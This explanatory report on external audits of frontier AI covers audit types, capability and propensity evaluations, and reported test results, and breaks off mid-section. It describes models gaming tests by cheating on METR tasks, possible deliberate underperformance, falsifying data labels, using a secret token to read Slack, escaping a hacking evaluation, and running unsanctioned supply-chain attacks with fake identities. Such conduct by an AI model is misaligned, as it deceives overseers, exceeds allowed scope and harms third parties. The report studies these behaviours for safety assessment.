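# Types of external audit of frontier AI systems and how each is meant to reduce catastrophic risk

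## What an external audit is, and the chain of causes it examines

In an external audit of frontier AI, people independent of the developer systematically examine an AI system, or the company that builds it, by gathering evidence and stating conclusions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems that are no more than a year behind the best. Supporters hope that such audits will make catastrophes less likely, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

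*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the field of AI auditing to 2014. Most early work checked whether a particular product, such as a recruitment tool or a medical diagnostic, met the requirements of its sector. The paper defines an audit broadly, as a systematic and independent way of gathering and weighing evidence about a system, an organisation or a process and reporting the result to stakeholders. This breadth matters for catastrophic risk because a dangerous AI system results from many decisions inside a company, and an auditor can examine those decisions as well as the software.

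An internal audit does similar work through a unit of the company that reports to its board. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but they may collude with the people they examine, and managers can ignore a recommendation that threatens the business if no outsider knows of it. External auditors are more credible but usually have much less access.

### Evaluation, verification and compliance

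Most of the work in an audit is either evaluation or verification. Evaluation measures a property of an AI system, such as how well it writes code that breaks into a network or how often it lies to its user. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a developer used no more computing power in training than it declared.

Writers differ on how much more than this an audit needs. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the London organisation Apollo Research, uses "auditing" loosely enough to cover evaluations. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work based on deep access to non-public information, and they wrote in January 2026 that such auditing did not yet exist. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of an Anthropic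 report on sabotage risk. They counted it among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it matters in practice because a developer who says outsiders have "audited" its model could mean anything from a few days of queries through a public interface to months of work with internal documents and staff.

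In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a company or its system with a fixed set of rules. In a risk audit, the auditor has no such rules and asks open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. Compliance audits are easier to repeat and compare, and Sharkey and colleagues call them the ideal where they are possible. They mostly aren't possible yet for catastrophic risk, because the science of AI safety is too young to have settled what a developer must do, and an auditor following a fixed list may check the wrong things. Mökander and colleagues add as a second reason that a general-purpose model has so many uses that no single sector's rules fit it.

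Three years later Brundage and colleagues still described the standards as nascent, though changing fast. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies voluntarily committed to outside auditing. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the document sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test and leaves the companies to develop standards together. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to have an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditor may be in place a month before those standards are.

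When standards are unfinished, an auditor can still hold a company to its own published policies, applicable law, or informal good practice. The company's policies are a weak basis by themselves. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release gives the auditor almost nothing to verify.

### The chain of causes

People care about an AI system's effects on the world, but an auditor who waits for those effects is too late to prevent them. Sharkey and colleagues therefore work backwards from the effects through their causes and consider what an auditor could check at each step. They cover only extreme risks, leaving out bias and fairness, and they give safety priority over cost and political feasibility.

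An external audit examines an AI system rather than just a model. A model is a trained neural network, which consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The system, as defined here, is the model together with its developer's prompts and any databases it retrieves information from. An auditor who tests only the model can miss dangers in the system. For example, a model might have no ability to attack computers on its own, but if a developer puts the manual for a piece of offensive hacking software into its standing instructions, it may learn how to use that software.

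The immediate cause of a system's effects is its behaviour, meaning what it actually does and in what circumstances. Behaviour depends partly on affordances, which are the system's resources and opportunities for acting on the world, such as an internet connection, a code interpreter or a large number of users. Sharkey and colleagues count tools and filters as affordances, since tools widen a system's opportunities and filters narrow them, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat tool use as a feature of the system itself. Behaviour also depends on capabilities (what the system could do) and propensities (how readily it does one thing rather than another). GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, had the capability to produce harmful content but usually lacked the propensity. It politely refused most requests for such content, but users who found the right trick wording (a "jailbreak") got it anyway.

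Capabilities and propensities come from the system's internal structure, meaning the algorithms that its weights and prompts implement. If auditors could read that structure, they could predict behaviour in untested situations. For example, if they could show that a network held no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could conclude that it would be unable to explain how to make a weapon from one. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues judged that research into these internals was at too early a stage to support confident claims of this kind.

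Internal structure comes in turn from learning. Most learning happens in pretraining, when the model processes an enormous body of text, but small adjustments afterwards can have disproportionately large effects. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% as much compute as pretraining, so they want the amount of auditing to depend on the expected gain in capability rather than the amount of training. A system can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. What a model can learn depends on the content of its training data, and how much it learns depends on "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

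Human decisions come earlier in the chain of causes. Training design determines the data, the algorithms, the amount of computation and what the system can interact with while it trains. Deployment design determines who gets access, when, and to which functions. Security determines whether a thief, or the system itself, can get access that nobody meant to grant. Governance, which includes the company's structure and incentives and outside regulation, shapes the decisions in all three areas.

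The word "chain" is therefore slightly misleading, because the causes form two branches that both lead to behaviour. Deployment design and security mainly affect affordances, while training design mainly affects capabilities and propensities. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capability and affordances as separate dimensions, and they want more auditing as either one increases.

### Three senses of "can"

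The claim that a system "can" do something is ambiguous, and what an audit has shown depends on which sense is meant. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three senses. A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with its current affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain for itself from its current position. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.

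The paper's example is arithmetic. In 2023, a model such as GPT-4 might have been unable to add two six-digit numbers, in which case six-digit addition was not among its contextual capabilities. With a web browser, it could find a calculator page, enter the numbers and read off the sum. Addition was then a reachable capability, even though nobody had taught the model to add or given it a calculator. A model whose weights are in cold storage and not loaded on any machine has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable capability.

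Let A be a system's absolute capabilities, and let C(a) and R(a) be its contextual and reachable capabilities when it has affordances a. Then C(a) ⊆ R(a) ⊆ A. Adding affordances enlarges C and R but does not change A. Risk can therefore rise without any change to the model's weights, because some behaviours that were only hypothetical become available.

A system that can instruct people in building biological weapons may hurt nobody while only trusted testers can use it, on the developer's own machines. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, malicious users can use the same system without the developer's controls. During ordinary pretraining, a model's absolute capabilities may grow a great deal while its contextual and reachable capabilities hardly change, because a model training on a fixed body of text can only predict more text. The capabilities it has gained become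 available when someone connects it to tools and users.

One of the framework's main recommendations is therefore that any proposal to widen a system's affordances should be audited, whether or not the company regards the change as a product launch. Such changes include new tools, looser filters, and "scaffolding", software that feeds a model's outputs back in as inputs so that it can work through a task in many steps. Online training counts too, because a model that learns from live conversations with the public is already acting on the world, even though the company may still describe it as "in training". Sharkey and colleagues also recommend that developers release systems in stages, with an audit before each, so that affordances never widen very much at once.

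Affordances are attractive to regulate because people can see and control them, unlike the inside of a neural network. But this control weakens as systems become more capable. A system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it has tiny contextual capabilities. If it can persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet, though, its reachable capabilities are large. Highly capable systems are also more tempting to steal and better able to copy themselves off the company's computers, so they may be more likely to gain unintended affordances.

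The word "any" in the definition of absolute capability creates a difficulty, because no tester can try every tool, prompt and helper program that somebody might later supply. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has a capability, but not conclusively that it lacks one.

### The five types of audit

Sharkey and colleagues assign five types of audit to different parts of this chain. Apollo Research's companion essay, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), explains how each type should reduce harm. The table combines these two sources, except for the timing of governance audits. That follows Brundage and colleagues, who propose periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly.

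| Type of audit | What the auditor examines | When | Route to less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System evaluations | The system's capabilities, propensities and internal structure; what it has learned and could learn | During and after training, and again when prompts or databases change | Finds dangerous systems before anyone gives them the affordances to do damage; shows researchers whether a safety technique worked; gives policymakers evidence |
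| Training design audits | Planned data, algorithms and computation; affordances during training | Before a training run or fine-tuning; continually if the system learns from live interaction | Prevents some dangerous systems from coming into existence and makes others less dangerous |
| Deployment audits | Plans for who may use the system and how; proposed tools and filters | Before each stage of release, including use inside the company | Stops a developer from intentionally granting excessive affordances |
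| Security audits | Defences against theft, misuse and escape by the system; plans for responding to incidents | Throughout development, especially when someone proposes new affordances | Reduces the chance that a system gains affordances unintentionally; limits the damage if it does |
| Governance audits | Structures, incentives and responsibilities in the developer, and in the bodies that regulate and audit it | Periodically | Exposes faults in decision-making so that the company or a regulator can correct them |

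The types of audit depend on one another. A deployment audit, for example, needs the results of system evaluations, because judging a plan to give the public access to a system requires some idea of what the system can do. Deployment and security audits both concern affordances, but they differ in whether the company intended them. Giving a model internet access on purpose is a deployment decision, while a model finding its own way online is a security failure.

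Every route in the table also depends on somebody acting on the finding. Sharkey and colleagues see little purpose in evaluating without an enforceable plan for what follows an alarming result, such as pausing training or cancelling a release. They also note that trying to draw out dangerous behaviour carries its own risks. The routes are arguments about how audits could reduce risk rather than measurements of what audits have achieved, and Apollo presents them as its current perspective in a young field.

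Earlier in 2023, Mökander and colleagues had divided audits more simply, by position in the supply chain. Governance audits examine the company that builds a model, model audits examine the trained model before its release, and application audits continuously examine the products that others build on it while those products are in use. Sharkey and colleagues kept the governance audit almost unchanged in the Apollo framework and took its three tasks directly from the earlier paper: reviewing whether the organisation's structures are adequate, creating a record of how it developed the system, and mapping who is responsible for what. The model audit is close to a system evaluation.

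The differences come from the harms each group had in mind. Mökander and colleagues started from a list that included discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation and malicious use. In their model audit, "information security" means how hard it is to extract training data from a model. Their scheme has no separate audit for theft of the model itself or for the plan for a training run before it starts, although auditors would review the training data and the development process. Their application audit, which might follow a medical chatbot while it is in use, has no exact counterpart among Apollo's five categories. Apollo's division is more useful for catastrophic risk, because a stolen model or a reckless training run can do harm before any application exists.

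### Who does the auditing

Sharkey and colleagues call the five-type framework agnostic about whether auditors are internal or external, and say that both kinds should have the power to examine every stage of development. Mökander and colleagues are stricter and want independent third parties to audit at all three of their levels.

In its case for external auditors, Apollo Research argues that a developer's employees, even with good intentions, may soften a finding because they do not want colleagues to think of them as the people who slow everything down. Apollo calls this "anticipatory obedience". External auditors may also be freer to publish their methods, and they see the work of several developers, while each developer usually sees only its own. If auditing makes a profit, they have more reason than a developer to spend it on better audits. Several audits should also catch more flaws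 than one audit, especially if the auditors make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, both will miss it only 9% of the time when their errors are independent, but close to 30% of the time when they run the same tests.

Apollo has an interest in this argument because it set out to be an external auditor, and it concedes that external auditors have some perverse incentives too. But there is also evidence of pressure on insiders from other sources. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its authority that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Among the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. There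 is some more encouraging evidence from AI, though less of it. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them.

Those government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A small set of specialised private evaluators works alongside them. Brundage and colleagues name METR and Apollo Research, which they describe as non-profits; SecureBio, which concentrates on biological risks; and Irregular, a security company that evaluated GPT-5's hacking abilities with OpenAI. The large professional services firms (PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and EY) have for some years sold AI audits to companies that want to manage more ordinary technological risks. For security audits, Apollo Research suggests that cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies may be the best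 choice.

Most external audits of frontier AI are system evaluations, one of Apollo's five types, and examine the same point in the chain. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, they found that outside assessors looked mainly at what models can do and, increasingly, at what they tend to do. Assessors paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk, to their safety culture, or to the controls around the model.

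## Evaluations of what a system can do

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to find out whether a system could do a particular harmful thing if someone wanted it to. Testing what a system tends to do when nobody is pushing it requires different methods and is harder. Sharkey and colleagues explain that a tester can prove a dangerous capability by finding just one setting in which it appears, but a claim about tendencies has to hold across a representative sample of all the settings the system might encounter.

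### From threat model to action

Testers start with a threat model, a description of who might use the system to cause harm and how. A threat model for hacking might describe a criminal who has broken into part of a company's network and tells an AI system to take over the rest. Testers cannot let the system attack a real company, so they build tasks that stand in for the threat. Some are capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which the system has to exploit a weakness in a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Others are cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks.

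The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most that the system can do. They refine their prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, and connect it to scaffolding so that it can work for hours. They may also fine-tune it, training it a little further on the kind of task being tested. Where they can, they use a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A bigger budget lets the model work longer and make more attempts.

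The score may be the share of attempts that succeed or the number of steps the model completes. METR uses a "time horizon" to put tasks of different difficulty on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

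The developer then compares the score with a threshold in its safety framework. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. No formula converts a score on a simulated network into that definition, so somebody has to judge whether the model meets it. Before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Under this standard, the company takes precautions unless it can rule out the danger, without waiting for proof of it.

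The last step is the action that the threshold triggers. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more forbidden hacking requests and set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk. Sharkey and colleagues suggest automating some of these actions, so that a training run stops if an evaluation raises concern.

In practice the comparison can be looser than this sequence suggests. METR evaluated whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, created a risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating outside anyone's control. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create either risk. The new score was on the existing trend, and METR saw no risky change in the model's affordances, architecture or training incentives, so it concluded that the model was a low-risk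 step. This conclusion depends on METR's earlier judgment about GPT-5 being correct.

### What a failed test proves

A success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure has several possible explanations besides inability.

A model can fail a test through bad luck even if it is capable of the task. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten will therefore fail ten straight attempts about 35% of the time. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts. Testers can address this problem by running more attempts, but that doesn't help if the elicitation is weak, because the same poor prompt or missing tool undermines every attempt.

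The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into several of these difficulties when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving at the token limit, so AISI expected better results with a higher limit.

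Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at such attacks. The following month AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

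With so few attempts, the rise from three completions to six could easily be luck. The success on Cooling Tower also does not prove that the April version already had the capability, since further training may have added it. But anyone who had relied on the April failure would have been wrong about Mythos Preview within weeks, even though no new product had launched.

The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that someone had already gained access to, and could not say how it would do against well-defended systems.

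A model might also fail on purpose, if it recognises a test and has some reason to appear weak. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading, and its answers made METR more confident in the measurements.

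Fine-tuning narrows the gap between what testers observe and what a model can do. Testers who only write prompts have to find words that bring out an ability. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a modest number of worked examples can stop the model from refusing or teach it to apply knowledge it already has to an unfamiliar kind of task. Sharkey and colleagues treat a fine-tuned model's performance as an approximate upper bound on what anyone could achieve by prompting alone. If the fine-tuned model also fails, users are much less likely to find a prompt that works.

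The bound is approximate because the tester may choose poor examples or train for too short a time, and so understate what the model can do. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something it did not know, in which case the test overstates what ordinary users could get from it. The higher result is still relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal it and do so. AISI's two accounts of Mythos Preview mention no fine-tuning, so the failures they report are weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than failures after fine-tuning would be.

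### When the successes are in doubt

A success proves a capability only if the model did what the task was supposed to require. This condition often did not hold in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and answers to questions about risk. METR did not list fine-tuning access among the things it received.

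METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard suite of software tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

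The time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

Counting every shortcut as a failure can underestimate a model that might have solved the problem without one. Counting shortcuts as successes credits the model with software skills it didn't show, although finding the shortcut may itself take considerable skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time human work.

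METR regarded none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. An outside evaluator that has to rely on the developer's figures gives less independent assurance than readers of its report might expect.

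### From test scores to real work

Even an accurate score on a computer-based task may be a poor guide to real-world harm. Language models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help a beginner make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people in a real laboratory.

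Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, in which they worked on five tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants used a harmless stand-in, and their only training was in safety and the general use of AI models. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

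The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference easily explained by chance (P = 0.759). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

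Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates: 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect of the mid-2025 models on novices like these, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none.

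The study's result also depended on both what the models could do and how well people drew it out of them, which a capability evaluation normally tries to separate. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An attacker with more skill or persistence might have got more out of the same systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

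The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. The participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and almost six months passed between the last session and publication. A model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would remove one obstacle the trial identified, but users might still struggle with manual technique. Measuring how much difference this makes would require another trial. Real attackers would also face problems that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and combining the separate steps into one project.

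Outside biology, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. It cites data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and the systems can manage only much shorter ones than METR's chart would suggest. Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, which are the tasks models do best. A capability score can therefore be too low as a measure of what the model could do, because of weak elicitation and small budgets, and too high as a measure of what somebody will achieve with it, because the test tasks are tidy. These errors need not cancel out, and readers cannot tell which is larger if the auditor reports only the score.

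### When models outgrow the tests

A test can measure an ability only while models fail some of it. By May 2026, AISI's set of short hacking tasks was close to the limit of what it could measure. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI kept the cap so that it could still compare models, though it knew this would understate their abilities.

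AISI had some warning of this pace from the same tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

Perfect scores were no longer unusual by the time GPT-6 Astra appeared in September. OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on a hacking benchmark. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported average scores of 100% in two of its three categories of short challenges. In the third, evading detection, Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

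AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

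Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes major caveats to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

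Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their findings on hardened systems do not contradict each other. Zero Energy is already much less useful as a test, because models' success rates rose from zero to 100%. AISI can now rank the two Astra models only by speed and cost. The median successful run cost $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older. AISI plans a new version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

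*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that METR was also finding AI research skills increasingly hard to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which models still do badly. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this leave models room to improve, but people have to mark them, which is slower than automatic scoring and depends on the marker's opinion.

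An evaluator can also study what AI is doing inside a company instead of relying on tests. METR did this at Anthropic and reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's AI progress. Newsroom America describes the published report as heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

### What happens after an alarming result

Capability evaluations are meant to reduce risk partly by leading developers to withhold dangerous systems or add safeguards to them. Anthropic suggested that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release, as Quinn notes in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*. AISI's results gave that claim some independent support, but they do not show that outside testing led Anthropic to withhold the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that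 used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch some of the requests that Astra does not refuse.

Either measure may only delay the threat. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites AISI's finding that models with freely downloadable weights trail the frontier by four to six months. The NCSC expects such models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A developer that withholds its system gives defenders those months to prepare, and how they use that time matters as much as the decision to withhold.

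This route also needs a measurement that can show whether a system has crossed a threshold or is clearly below it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol could not show either. A developer might be tempted to relax its biological safeguards because of Hong and colleagues' trial, but the trial's null result is a poor reason to do so, because it rests on a small number of successes with year-old models.

Governments can use less precise evidence. An official can issue a warning once there is a credible demonstration that a capability exists, which is what these tests do best. The tests rarely produce the convincing failure by a model that a developer would need to clear it as safe. The NCSC published advice alongside the Zero Energy result, telling organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It said it was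 possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also warned, however, against reading the result as proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The NCSC acknowledged that its recommendations were old, but said the evidence made them more urgent.

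That evidence came too late to affect the first release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun offering to customers in September. Another reason testing had slowed was that AISI had paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after an incident during one of them. AISI announced only on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its work.

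## Evaluations of what a system tends to do, and of its internal workings

A propensity evaluation measures how readily a system does something harmful when it could do otherwise. Testers use it mainly for harms that no user has asked for, such as deceiving the people who supervise the system or attacking computers that its task doesn't involve. Sharkey and colleagues call these tests "alignment evaluations", because a system counts as aligned if it tends to do what its developers and users intend.

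One example cannot establish a tendency, so testers have to estimate an average over all the situations in which the system will be used. If a situation s makes up a share w(s) of all use, and the system misbehaves in it with probability p(s), the overall failure rate is Σ w(s)p(s). Nobody knows the shares before release or can list every situation, so testers work from a sample. If the sample leaves out situations in which the system often misbehaves, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and more runs of the same sample won't correct it.

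### What a clean record allows

Suppose a system misbehaves in none of n independent trials. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which n trials would produce no failures 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

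OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with far more than 300 runs. Before the release, Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. For those runs, the upper bound on the falsification rate is 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate measured without the explanation. A tester who used only the prompts with the explanation would have missed the falsification despite the large number of runs.

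Concluding from a clean test record that a system is safe therefore requires assuming that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use it, and that it behaves the same way in both. Additional test runs do not support either assumption.

OpenAI tried to meet the first one by sampling 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new last turn while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 and Sol received 73. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Neither model received a 4. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running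 service and used it to read Slack messages.

Astra's rate is about 630 serious flags per million tasks, which is more useful for judging ordinary use than a score on deliberately hard cases. But OpenAI's employees may ask for different things than its customers do, and a test that replaces one turn could miss misbehaviour that develops over several turns. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety outside it.

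### Two tests of staying in scope

The situations that matter for catastrophic risk may be too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary work, so testers also have to look for them on purpose. Two incidents in July 2026, both during hacking tests, showed them where to look. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest tests after running one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and finding that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

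OpenAI and AISI each built a test based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking puzzles, and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby part of the test's infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave this "honeypot" alone, even if it repeatedly fails to solve the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

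AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools and the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that AISI could start the model partway through a long task by giving it a summary of the work so far. AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which here meant getting malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the challenge.

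Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI measured these rates with the classifiers meant to block such activity switched off.

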